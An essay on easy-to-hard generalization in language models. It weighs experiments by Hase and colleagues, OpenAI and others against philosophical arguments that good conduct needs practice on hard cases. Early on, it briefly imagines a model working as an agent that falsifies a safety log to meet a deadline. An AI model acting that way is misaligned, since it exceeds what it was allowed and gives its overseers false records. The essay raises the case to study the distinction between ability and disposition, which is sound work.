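# Easy-to-hard generalization and the case for training AI on hard cases

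## The idea that hard cases need hard practice, and the findings that question it

Easy-to-hard generalization is a machine-learning model's performance on hard test items after training only on easy ones. Researchers study it partly because hard training examples cost more to produce and the people who label them make more mistakes. It also matters for how language models behave. Developers who want a model to act well in ethically difficult situations can train it on difficult cases (hard-case training), or train it on plain cases and rely on it to generalize to difficult ones.

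In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Mixtral-8x7B ten third-grade questions with answers, then tested it on college questions. It did almost as well as when the ten examples were college questions. With Llama-2-70b, however, third-grade examples produced only 57% of the gain that college examples did. Advice on forming human character, by contrast, supports practice on hard cases. According to this advice, people become brave by facing danger, and someone who has been honest only when honesty required no sacrifice has not yet learned to be honest. The general form of this advice is the deliberate-practice intuition that skill or good conduct in difficult cases requires practice on difficult cases.

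### How a model learns, and what it might learn

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The text includes chemistry textbooks, exam papers, court judgments, advice columns and novels about betrayal. The phrase "trained only on easy cases" refers only to training after pretraining, so a model described this way has already read about many hard cases.

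Fine-tuning is further training, done afterwards on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again. In-context examples have a similar effect without changing any weights. The user puts a few solved problems into the prompt, and the model follows their pattern for as long as they stay there. Hase and colleagues use the word "finetuning" for both, but the ten third-grade questions were in-context examples, so they did not change Mixtral's weights.

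Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked answers for the model to copy. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a program that checks a sum, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to score the first one's outputs. Of these methods, reinforcement learning is the closest to what people mean by practice.

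Ten questions for eight-year-olds cannot have taught Mixtral any college science. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples bring out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, which is usually called elicitation, and they do not conclude that the examples teach new skills. If this account is right, the finding concerns how little it takes to get a capable model to use what it already knows. Hard material may still have been indispensable during pretraining, when the model acquired that knowledge.

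For conduct, we also need to distinguish ability from disposition. A model that has the ability to work out what to do can give the answer when asked. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way. For example, a model might answer in a quiz that an engineer may not falsify a safety log to meet a deadline. The same model, working as an agent with its own deadline and write access to the log, might falsify it even though it understands the question perfectly well.

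Aristotle draws nearly this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In the arts, he argues, it is enough that the product has the right qualities and the maker has the knowledge. A just act requires that the agent know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Of these three conditions, knowledge counts for little or nothing. He compares people who study ethics without practising it to patients who listen attentively to the doctor but follow none of the orders.

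Aristotle's word for a settled state like this is *hexis*. Vigani notes in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* that scholars dispute the translation "disposition", partly because a *hexis* involves more than outward behaviour. A virtuous person acts well willingly, while a merely continent person does the same thing despite a contrary desire. For models, we have to use "disposition" in the thinner sense of a tendency to act, which can be measured from conduct. Experiments on conduct don't settle whether anything in a model corresponds to Aristotle's inner harmony.

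### Where the intuition comes from

Its oldest statement is in the same book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that we have sight before we use it, but we acquire the virtues, like the arts, by practising them. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and they become just by doing just acts. He then uses bodily strength to make the point about difficulty. Strength comes from eating well and undergoing exertion, and the strong man is most able to do both. Likewise, we become courageous by standing our ground against frightening things, and courage then makes us better able to do so.

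A little further on, Aristotle writes that "both art and virtue are always concerned with what is harder". He is explaining why ethics must deal with pleasures and pains, and has just quoted Heraclitus saying that pleasure is harder to fight than anger. The difficulty he means is resisting a temptation that one recognizes as a temptation. He is not recommending that students of virtue work through dilemmas, though the line can seem to support that when read alone.

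Two of Aristotle's other remarks suggest that hard practice isn't always good. He says that too much exercise destroys strength, just as too little does, and that playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, which is why learners need a teacher. The second remark can also be applied to models. If the people who write the hard cases often get the answers wrong, a model that trains on them is trained to repeat their mistakes.

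Contemporary philosophers have developed the comparison between virtue and skill into a theory. Stichter's *Virtue as a Skill* defends the strong version, that a virtue is a kind of practical skill, and adopts findings from research on expertise, including the psychologist Anders Ericsson's work on deliberate practice. Experience alone does not make an expert, because people reach an acceptable level and then stop improving. On this account, easy cases can make a learner competent, but getting better requires "continually striving to do things that you currently cannot do", with feedback on specific errors and a plan for correcting them. Stichter quotes the psychologist Darcia Narvaez, who compares moral judgment to music, saying that most people learn enough from ordinary life to carry a tune but not enough to become musicians.

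Stichter accepts that his view makes full virtue rare. He thinks we might reasonably treat morality like traffic law, which requires drivers to be competent but not expert. Applied to models, his argument supports hard practice mainly when a developer wants a model to handle rare and serious situations well, which takes something closer to expertise. It gives little support for hard practice if the goal is a model that is decent in ordinary exchanges.

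Julia Annas's *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) also models virtue on skill, but it emphasises that the learner must understand what the skill or virtue is and must want to learn it, according to the summary in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (Adams, 2015). Annas calls this requirement the "drive to aspire". In a passage that Stichter quotes, she describes progress from mechanically following a rule or a model to an expert's understanding, which responds to the particulars of each situation. This does not obviously support training on hard cases. If understanding the point of honesty is what lets a person be honest in a situation unlike any before, then plain cases might convey that point perfectly well, perhaps better than murky ones. Annas belongs to the tradition behind the intuition that hard cases need hard practice, but her account would also make sense of a good deal of easy-to-hard generalization.

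All of these authors write about human beings. The argument that language models need hard-case training for the same reasons is a reconstruction from their work. It assumes that training a model resembles human practice in the relevant respects, a premise they had no reason to defend.

### Reid, Pincoffs and the plain path

Some moral philosophers, writing about people rather than machines, have opposed this intuition, among them the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. Shepherd's *Practical structure and moral skill* quotes him as calling duty "a plain path, which the upright in heart can rarely mistake". Reid holds that intricate cases seldom arise in practice, and that when they do, the learned have no great advantage over anyone else. In *Morals* (1788, modernised in an online edition of 2011), he extends this even to conflicts between virtues. He considers it self-evident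 that gratitude should win when it and generosity call for different acts, and that justice should win over both. He also advises people to avoid temptation when they can, which is close to the opposite of practising on it.

Reid thinks moral judgment develops partly with time but much more through practice in moral matters. He thinks a person who grew up without society would show hardly any moral judgment. But the practice he has in mind is calm attention to one's own conduct and other people's, and he never says it has to be difficult.

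Shepherd rejects Reid's claim that upright people can plainly see the right path. People regularly fail with their children and partners, or when they are stressed or tired, and they have trouble seeing what is right in unfamiliar or somewhat complicated situations. The failures don't weaken Reid's claim much, since someone who snaps at a child after a bad day usually knows better. But Shepherd seems to be right about the trouble seeing what is right, because Reid's ranking of justice over gratitude over generosity doesn't help when two duties of justice conflict.

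But Shepherd also doubts the intuition's more hopeful conclusions. He accepts that skill grows through deliberate practice but argues that moral life mostly fails to provide it. In his view, feedback on moral choices is neither rigorous nor stable, and skill transfers poorly between unlike settings, so a morally excellent professor would start nearly from scratch on a battlefield. Shepherd reports that Stichter answered a similar criticism by saying moral learning should aim at competence, for which the feedback is clearer. Shepherd limits his pessimism to humans and leaves open that some psychologically advanced agent could do better in a society able to supply the right practice. Training can give a model thousands of repetitions with a score after each one, but it can't guarantee that the scores are right, which was already the difficulty with hard moral cases.

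In *Quandary ethics* (1971), Pincoffs objects to the attention that philosophers give to hard cases. The article opens by describing a consensus that the business of ethics is with problems, defined as "situations in which it is difficult to know what one should do" (quoted in Huff, *What Does Knowledge Have to do with Ethics?*). Pincoffs thought this consensus was mistaken. *On Pincoffs's Conception of Ethics* (1994) attributes to him the claims that the virtues were central to ancient ethics, that the modern change of orientation was unjustified, and that modern ethics wrongly reduces morality to conscientiousness. On this view, a training set full of dilemmas would address only a small part of good character. But Pincoffs's objection is about priorities, and one can agree that dilemmas are a minor part of ethics and still want to know how a model will behave when it meets one.

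### Three claims in one

Aristotle's soldier and Narvaez's musician are learning different kinds of things, and the intuition is appealing partly because it treats them as the same. It contains at least three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The first claim is that a learner can't acquire the ability to work out the answers to hard cases without practicing on them. This is Stichter's point about striving beyond one's present level, and it applies to chess and surgery as much as to ethics. The third-grade experiment bears most directly on this claim, though pretraining may have already supplied some of the ability.

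The second argument is about weighing values against each other. A learner who has seen many cases in which only honesty was at stake, and many in which only kindness was, knows that both count. But those cases don't determine how much each counts when telling the truth will hurt someone, and it seems that only a case involving both could. Aristotle gives this claim some support when he writes that particular cases fall under no art or precept, and that agents must consider for themselves what suits the occasion, as in medicine or navigation. Reid would deny it, since he thinks the order of precedence is evident without examples. The claim may also be false for language models, because human writing contains many examples of people weighing honesty against kindness. A pretrained model may already have learned how much each counts and need only a prompt to apply what it learned.

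The third claim is about holding firm under pressure, when the right answer may be obvious. The soldier knows he should not run, but before practice he lacks the settled tendency to stay. Stichter discusses the philosopher Robert Roberts's proposal that some virtues, the "virtues of will power", consist largely of techniques for managing one's impulses. Techniques improve with use against real resistance. It is doubtful that a language model has impulses to manage, but it can still face something that works like pressure, such as a user who keeps insisting or a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and its conduct can get worse as a result.

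Most research on easy-to-hard generalization leaves out this third kind of difficulty. Hase and colleagues say that a problem can be hard for people because it needs specialised training or a long time, because they are left unsure of their solution, because equally expert people disagree about it, or because the reliable method is costly. These all concern finding the correct answer, and a temptation is not hard in any of these ways.

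### The challenge, premise by premise

The findings on easy training data do not refute the deliberate-practice intuition by themselves. They do so only with some further premises, which an opponent of hard-case training might set out like this:

1. Language models that train only on easy items do nearly as well on hard test items as models that train on hard ones.
2. The result does not depend on one way of grading difficulty. It holds when "hard" means what models get wrong as well as when it means what people find hard.
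3. It holds for the methods that developers use to shape conduct, including reinforcement learning and the training of reward models.
4. Easy ethical cases supply or elicit what a model needs for hard ones, including how competing considerations weigh against each other.
5. The human evidence for hard practice is weaker than the tradition assumes, or else it depends on features of human learners that models lack.
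6. Dispositions carry over from easy cases to hard ones as abilities do, so that a model which acts well in plain situations will also act well under pressure.

The conclusion is that a model can come to act well in difficult ethical cases without hard-case training.

Comparisons of test scores can establish the first three premises, and if all three are true, they seriously weaken the claim about acquiring the ability, at least for pretrained models. They do little to weaken the claim about weighing, which premise 4 addresses. Premise 4 is partly theoretical, because it concerns when a set of easy examples determines the answers to hard ones. The challenge would be valid without premise 5, but a defender of the intuition could then point to centuries of human experience and ask why a few benchmark results should outweigh it.

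The argument depends most on premise 6, which the other premises support least. Science exam scores cannot confirm it, because an exam gives the model no reason to do anything except answer correctly. Testing it requires behavioral experiments in which a model trained on plain cases faces a situation where it would benefit from acting badly.

The word "nearly" in premise 1 also needs scrutiny. It matters very little if a model scores two points below its rival on a college science test. But a small average shortfall in conduct could consist of a few serious failures in exactly the rare situations that hard-case training is for.

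## Models trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from Hase and colleagues. The ten third-grade questions they gave to Mixtral were a small part of that evidence. Even people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% of specialised physics questions wrong. To find out what a developer would lose by doing without hard training data, the researchers took questions with known answers, treated the hard ones as if nobody could label them, and trained models only on the easy ones.

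### Four sets of questions and seven ways to grade them

The questions came from four public datasets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, grades 3 to 8. The researchers took 1,746 high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. GSM8k has arithmetic word problems. One of the hard problems is to calculate what a commuter pays a driving service in a year, given the distance, price per mile, working days and a monthly bonus.

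Hase and colleagues graded these questions in seven ways, though no dataset had all seven measures. Six are based on human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking required (from remembering a fact up to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the probability that several smaller models assign to the correct answer, averaged over versions trained on different amounts of data.

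Llama-2-70b, the open Meta model used in most of the experiments, did worse on questions that these measures rated as harder, except when MMLU questions were rated by answer length. The measures therefore capture something, but they agree poorly with one another. In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase suggested that this is because problems vary along many dimensions. For example, one problem may need difficult reasoning about common knowledge, while another needs simple reasoning about something obscure. If so, a set of questions that is easy by school grade probably includes some that are hard in another respect, and a model trained on it gets a little practice on hard questions too.

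The researchers trained the models in three ways. For in-context learning, they put ten solved questions into the prompt, or eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k, where the examples usually included worked reasoning. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to pick the right answer from the model's internal activity, without changing the model's weights. QLoRA fine-tunes the model with modest computing resources by training a small number of added weights. The probes and QLoRA used 160 training questions, which for QLoRA meant about twelve updates to the weights. The training set was small because a fair comparison needs as many hard training questions as easy ones, with enough hard ones left over for the test, and MMLU had only 603 college questions in total.

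### The Supervision Gap Recovered

To compare the two kinds of training, Hase and colleagues define the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are scores on the same hard test questions. "Easy" is the score after training on easy examples, "Hard" is the score after training on hard ones, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot score, with no examples. If a model answers 50% of the hard questions zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, then easy training has added 8 points and hard training 10, so the SGR is 80%.

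The SGR becomes meaningless when hard training barely helps. For example, a model might get 50% of 200 hard test questions right zero-shot and 50.5% after hard training, a gain of one question. The SGR would then be 200% if easy training gained two questions and −100% if it lost one, even though those results differ by only three questions out of 200.

This is a real concern for the experiments because the gains were modest. With randomly chosen examples and questions of all difficulties, ten examples raised Llama-2-70b from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC and from 48.3% to 56.8% on MMLU. An SGR for these datasets divides one difference of a few points by another. The ratio also doesn't measure how accurate the model is. Scores of 10%, 18% and 20% give an SGR of 80% too, even though the model fails at least four in five hard questions.

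### What easy examples did for Llama-2

With in-context examples, the SGR was between about 70% and 100% on every human measure in the main comparison. The margins below are the 95% confidence intervals that Hase and colleagues report.

| Dataset and measure | Easy training examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 |
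| ARC, kind of thinking | levels 1–2 | levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU, level | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 |

The ARC result by school grade is solid. The others are much less precise than "70% to 100%" implies, and the StrategyQA interval runs from below zero to well over 100%. The paper calls the results statistically significant, but it tests only whether the SGR differs from zero, and the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. An estimate of 97% with a margin of 59 points makes it unlikely that high-school questions are useless, but it doesn't establish that they are as good as college questions.

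The results were weakest on problems that need several steps of reasoning. With QLoRA, the SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on the other three datasets but was lower on GSM8k. Hase and colleagues point out that easy and hard training worked equally well when they tested on all of GSM8k instead of only its hard problems. That result is useful to someone who wants a good average, but not to someone concerned with hard cases, because the easier test problems make up for the shortfall on the hard ones. Hase told Filan that the gap seems to grow when a model trains on short reasoning problems and then has to solve long ones.

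Learning how to lay out a solution probably also raised the GSM8k figure. On the full range of problems, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% zero-shot and 56.2% after eight worked examples. Eight examples cannot have taught it that much arithmetic, so much of the jump probably came from seeing the layout, which a two-step problem demonstrates about as well as an eight-step one. Such gains add equally to the numerator and denominator of the SGR, which pushes it toward 100%.

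The SGR fell as the gap in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, it was close to 100% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples, and the 57% already mentioned with third-grade examples. Model size made little difference on MMLU, where the SGR was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### When easy data is the better choice

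The comparison so far has used equal numbers of easy and hard examples, all with correct answers, so it doesn't account for hard data costing more and containing more errors. Hase and colleagues tested each disadvantage separately with linear probes on Llama-2-70b.

The first test compared easy and hard training sets of equal cost, from 10 to 320 questions, on the assumption that a hard question costs twice as much as an easy one. The evidence offered for this ratio is that MMLU contains nearly twice as many high-school questions as college ones in these subjects. More often than not, the easy set gave the higher score on hard test questions. The second test used corrupted labels, with twice the error rate in the hard set as in the easy set. Training on easy data gave better results once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy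 training data* (Hase, 2024), a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, gives medicine and law as fields where this could save effort, since expert labels there are expensive and often disagree.

The label test quantifies the worry about bad lyre teachers, since the people who write answers to moral dilemmas may well be wrong more than a fifth of the time. However, the experimenters added the errors themselves and knew how many there were. Someone who collects answers to moral dilemmas has no answer key to measure the error rate against.

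### Chess puzzles that easy puzzles did not help with

Researchers at OpenAI ran similar experiments at about the same time, with less encouraging results. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes them. One set used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates each puzzle on the Elo scale by treating every attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to predict the first move of the solution, using only puzzles rated no higher than a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300. Most of the training sets contained 50,000 puzzles, over three hundred times as many examples as Hase's probes and QLoRA runs usually had.

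Training on easy puzzles improved the models' average performance across all test puzzles, even when the training cutoff was a rating of 800. The benefit extended past the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, the models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse, so the SGR numerator for those puzzles was zero or negative.

This result is some evidence against the view that easy examples just bring out what a model already has. The models' pretraining data included chess games, and Burns and colleagues say that they included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The models had therefore seen a great deal of strong chess, but training on 50,000 easy puzzles didn't bring out that skill on the hardest ones. The view may still be right, because the games record the moves people made, which are often not the best moves,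 so perhaps the models never acquired the skill that the hardest puzzles require. In either case, a developer who had looked only at the average would have missed the failure.

For ordinary language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that answers it correctly and consistently. They then raised the maximum difficulty of the training questions while keeping the number of examples fixed, and accuracy generally rose. Small models improved up to a point and then got worse, usually when the training questions became too hard for them to fit. Large models often did well when trained on easy examples.

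The test sets contained questions of every difficulty, so this isn't quite evidence about hard questions. The experiment also didn't compare easy training with hard training. Raising the limit adds hard examples to the easy ones, so the result supports training on a mixture over training on easy examples alone. Four of the 22 language datasets in the wider study consist of moral judgments, which would be especially relevant here, but the researchers left the dataset names out of their plots, so readers can't tell whether the moral tasks behaved like the rest.

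In a third experiment, by contrast, models generalized very well after training only on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions, as judged by GPT-4 in pairwise comparisons. Burns and colleagues suspect that this result is partly an illusion, because GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier. If the ratings are largely noise, the "easy" set contains many hard questions, so models trained on it don't have to generalize from easy questions alone. The same doubt applies to any weak measure of difficulty, including question length in Hase's experiments.

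Hase told Filan that the OpenAI appendix had "quite positive results". That description fits the large models on language tasks and the average chess scores, but not the chess puzzles rated above 2000.

### Earlier results in favour of hard examples

Two older papers had already found that models learn more from hard examples. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tracked how confident RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, was in the correct answer to each training question during training. They then trained new copies, each on a third of the data. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense about which person or thing a sentence refers to, accuracy was 69.4% with the easiest third, 73.3% with a random third, 77.9% with the hardest third, and 78.7% with the third on which the model's confidence varied most. Training on all of the data gave 79.7%.

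These differences are large and all point the same way, but two other findings complicate them. First, when the researchers cut the training set to the most ambiguous 17%, the model performed at chance. Training worked again once they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones. Second, many of the hardest examples turned out to be mistakes. Two of the researchers checked WinoGrande items and found that 67% of those a simple detector had flagged as suspicious were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it had passed.

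Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied in-context examples in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, mainly with GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for programming. On GSM8k, accuracy was 58.5% with a prompt of problems that took many reasoning steps and 43.0% with a prompt of simple problems. The total amount of reasoning in the prompt didn't explain the difference, because twenty-four three-step examples gave only 51%, while eight nine-step examples, with the same 72 steps in total, gave the 58.5%.

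According to the paper's text, the complex prompt gained most of its lead over the simple one on problems with fewer steps, and the two did about equally well on hard problems. The caption of the accompanying figure partly contradicts this, since it has complex prompts doing better on the complex GSM8k cases. If the text is right, the experiment shows that hard examples help with easy questions, but it isn't evidence that hard questions need hard examples.

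Hase and colleagues knew of both papers and present their findings as a contrast, based on more measures of difficulty and several datasets and model sizes. They attribute the difference between their results and those of still older work on neural networks to pretraining, because Llama-2 had learned far more before fine-tuning. That explanation fits the RoBERTa results well but the GPT-3 results less well, and the small models that Fu and colleagues tried showed no meaningful benefit from complex prompts. Different test questions may explain part of the disagreement, since RoBERTa's scores come from whole test sets and Hase's come only from hard questions.

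### Correct answers to easy questions, or doubtful answers to all of them

The title of the OpenAI paper refers to weak-to-strong generalization, a different design that people often discuss together with this one. A weak model labels questions of every difficulty, getting many wrong, and a strong model then trains on those labels. The strong model usually does better than the weak one. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two, and adding a training term that encouraged confidence raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

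In easy-to-hard training, by contrast, all the labels are correct, so the model has no mistakes to imitate. Hase explained to Filan how the two designs are related by imagining one person who labels the data. If this person labels only the questions they know they can answer, the result is easy-to-hard training. If they do their best on every question, the result is weak-to-strong training. In ethics, a developer who writes plain cases with answers that nobody doubts is doing easy-to-hard training, while one who asks ordinary raters to judge dilemmas is doing weak-to-strong training.

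The two designs also use different baselines, so their percentages aren't comparable. Burns and colleagues measure progress from the weak teacher's score, while the SGR measures it from the strong model's own zero-shot score. In the earlier example, the model scored 50% zero-shot, 58% after limited training and 60% after full training. If its weak teacher scored 40%, the model recovered 18 out of 20 points (90%) measured from the teacher's score, but 8 out of 10 (80%) measured from its own zero-shot score. The choice of baseline matters most when the strong model already beats its teacher. In the chess experiments, some models that learned from much weaker ones ended up below their own zero-shot score, which a comparison with the teacher alone would not reveal.

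Noisy labels also make the result depend on when researchers stop training, because a strong model begins to copy its teacher's errors as training goes on. Hase told Filan that his group didn't see this with clean, easy labels. Longer prompts usually helped, and training the probes on more data kept improving scores on hard questions. On this evidence, a modest set of easy cases with reliable answers is safer to train on than a large set with doubtful answers.

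### Had the models seen the answers before?

All four datasets are public, so Llama-2's pretraining data may include the test questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that their models are repeating memorised answers. They found evidence of this problem in one model, Qwen-72B, which appears to have been trained on StrategyQA with worked reasoning included.

Contamination doesn't automatically produce a high SGR, because memorised answers would raise the zero-shot score as well. But it could produce one if a model needs to see a few examples before it reproduces memorised answers. Easy examples may trigger this as well as hard ones do, and the SGR would then be near 100% without any generalization. The researchers' only response is to recommend tests on private questions or on questions written after the model's training data was collected. Contamination remains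 the most serious weakness of the study, though the researchers are right that it affected all research on open models at the time.

The easy examples may only elicit what the model already learned in pretraining. Filan asked whether this makes the results unrepresentative, since people eventually want AI to do things it does not already know how to do. Hase answered that he finds the results promising for cases where a model is already competent and needs only some steering. When the model must do something truly novel, he thinks the situation looks more like older research on compositional generalization (combining familiar parts in new ways), where neural networks often failed.

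Values may not fit the first use as well as science does. Hase agreed with Filan that learning biology and learning to act on human values feel different, because knowledge of the world is useful to a model throughout pretraining and it's less clear that good values are. He thought the results for values could turn out worse. To find out, he proposed the kind of experiment needed to test the sixth premise, which would train a model on incomplete guidance about what is good for people and then check its behaviour in scenarios where someone has carefully established which actions are harmful.

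### Are the examples teaching only the format?

A sceptic might say that ten examples only show the model how to answer a multiple-choice question. If so, any ten would do, and we would learn nothing from comparing easy examples with hard ones.

Hase and colleagues tested whether examples help only by showing the model the format. They used trivial questions in the same format, such as what we use to wash dishes (soap) and what colour the sky is when it's sunny. These worked less well than real science questions, so format alone did not explain the examples' effect. Scores on hard questions also varied with the difficulty of the examples, even though every prompt had the same format, and in three out of four comparisons the best prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin. Oddly, hard examples did not improve Llama-2-70b's scores on StrategyQA in this test, which left out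 worked reasoning.

Format therefore explains a good part of the effect, but not all of it. Hase told Filan that trivial prompts account for "probably somewhere around half" of the effect. He attributes this half to making the model answer truthfully, and the rest to telling it which subject it is dealing with. The estimate changes how to interpret an SGR. Suppose that trivial examples take a model from 50% to 55%, easy ones take it to 58% and hard ones to 60%. The SGR is still 80%, but if we count only the improvement over trivial examples, easy training provides 3 points out of 5, or 60%. Trivial questions, such as those about dish soap, would score 50% on the original measure, so an SGR of 57% for third-grade science is only a small improvement over them.

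### What happens with more training data

The SGR compares training on easy examples with training on a few hard ones. Ten or 160 hard examples may be far too few to show the value of hard training, so hard data could still have a large advantage at full scale even when the SGR is 97%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the best difficulty for training problems depends on how many there are. They fine-tuned mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. For a fixed number of training problems, intermediate difficulty gave the best results, and the best level became harder as the number grew. Removing the hardest tenth of the data helped when the dataset was small but hurt when it was large. Removing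 the easiest tenth had little benefit for small datasets and a clear benefit for large ones.

Liu and colleagues generated artificial arithmetic problems in which the number of operations sets the difficulty. They first familiarised a model with problems of up to 6 or 8 operations, then fine-tuned it at one level of difficulty and tested it on problems of 2 to 20 operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved its results on easy tests and worsened them on hard ones. Fine-tuning on very hard problems with too little data worsened its results everywhere, because the model failed to learn even the kind of problem it was training on. With more data, fine-tuning on hard problems began to improve its results on hard tests, while easy problems added little.

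This explains much of the disagreement between the earlier findings. Hase's training sets were tiny, and easy data does relatively well at that size. The chess models trained on tens of thousands of easy puzzles and moved toward being good at easy puzzles. It also limits what Hase could infer from scores rising with more easy data, since the largest training set in the cost experiment had 320 questions. Easy cases are a sensible choice for a developer with a few hundred examples, but a developer with many thousands will likely get worse results by leaving out the hard ones.

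Still, the best difficulty isn't a simple function of size. When Liu and colleagues divided three large datasets into thirds by difficulty, training on the middle third worked best for one mathematical collection (68.3%, against 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard). For another, the easy third was narrowly best. On science questions, the easy and middle thirds both scored about 53%, and the hard third scored 41.2%. The test questions covered a range of difficulties, so these results show which training data is best overall, not which is best for hard questions.

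### Newer models and other tasks

Other recent studies vary Hase's design and have mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning-type problems that can be drawn as graphs, and tested them on larger, harder ones. Every training method improved performance on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies worked answers. That exception matters for the first premise because this is the most common way to train on examples.

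*MetaLint* (2025) found something similar in software. Its main model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, was trained on coding rules whose violations are easy to detect automatically and tested on rules that are harder to check. Supervised fine-tuning was needed mainly to teach the required output format, but a later stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, encouraged transfer to the hard rules.

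The most suggestive result in *MetaLint* comes from a control experiment in which the same model was trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with a general request to find problems in the code instead of a statement of the specific rule. Under strict scoring, this version detected none of the violations in the hard test. The easy examples had taught the model to apply a rule it was given, and they didn't help on the hard test when the rule was left out. Detecting a bad line of code is very different from being honest, but if conduct works the same way, plain cases that come with a stated principle should carry over to hard cases better than plain cases alone. This is similar to Annas's view that a learner must grasp the point of a virtue.

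Several studies support training on a mix of easy and hard problems. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,500 GSM8k problems and measured consistency, or whether a model that solves a hard problem also solves a related easier one. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than all hard. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them. Students that trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, improved but generally did worse than those that trained on a broad mixture.

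None of these experiments repeats Hase's comparison on a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The original test questions would no longer suit such a model, because if it answers nearly all of them zero-shot, the denominator of the SGR is close to zero. In the closest broad re-examination, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and found that neither easy nor hard data helps consistently across the whole range of difficulty. They also rated the difficulty of questions differently, by which ones other language models get wrong.

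## Difficulty measured by what models get wrong

Language models often miss questions that people would not call hard. One ARC question, written for third-graders, asks whether a ball rolling along the ground will stop, slow down, speed up or carry on as before when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got this wrong. When Kordi and colleagues ranked the ARC questions by how thousands of models had answered them, this one landed in the hardest tenth, while an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do landed in the easiest tenth.

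Calling a question "hard" can mean that people tend to get it wrong, that models do, that it needs specialised knowledge, that it is long, or that it takes many steps. Adding up forty prices takes many steps but no special knowledge. Another question describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another and asks what kind of enzyme it is. Answering it takes college biology but only one step, and it is very easy for models. What a model has achieved by doing well on "hard" questions after training on "easy" ones therefore depends on which meaning is used.

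### How item response theory estimates difficulty

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It starts from a table of who answered which question correctly, and it estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. Kordi and colleagues use its simplest version, the Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

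The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. A language model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3. For a stronger model with ability 3, the chances are 95% and 50%. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave these chances unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero.

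A fitting procedure searches for the model abilities and question difficulties that best explain the table of results. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong, so a "hard" question here is just one that many models fail. The joint estimate should therefore sort questions in much the same order as average accuracy, although Kordi and colleagues present it as an improvement.

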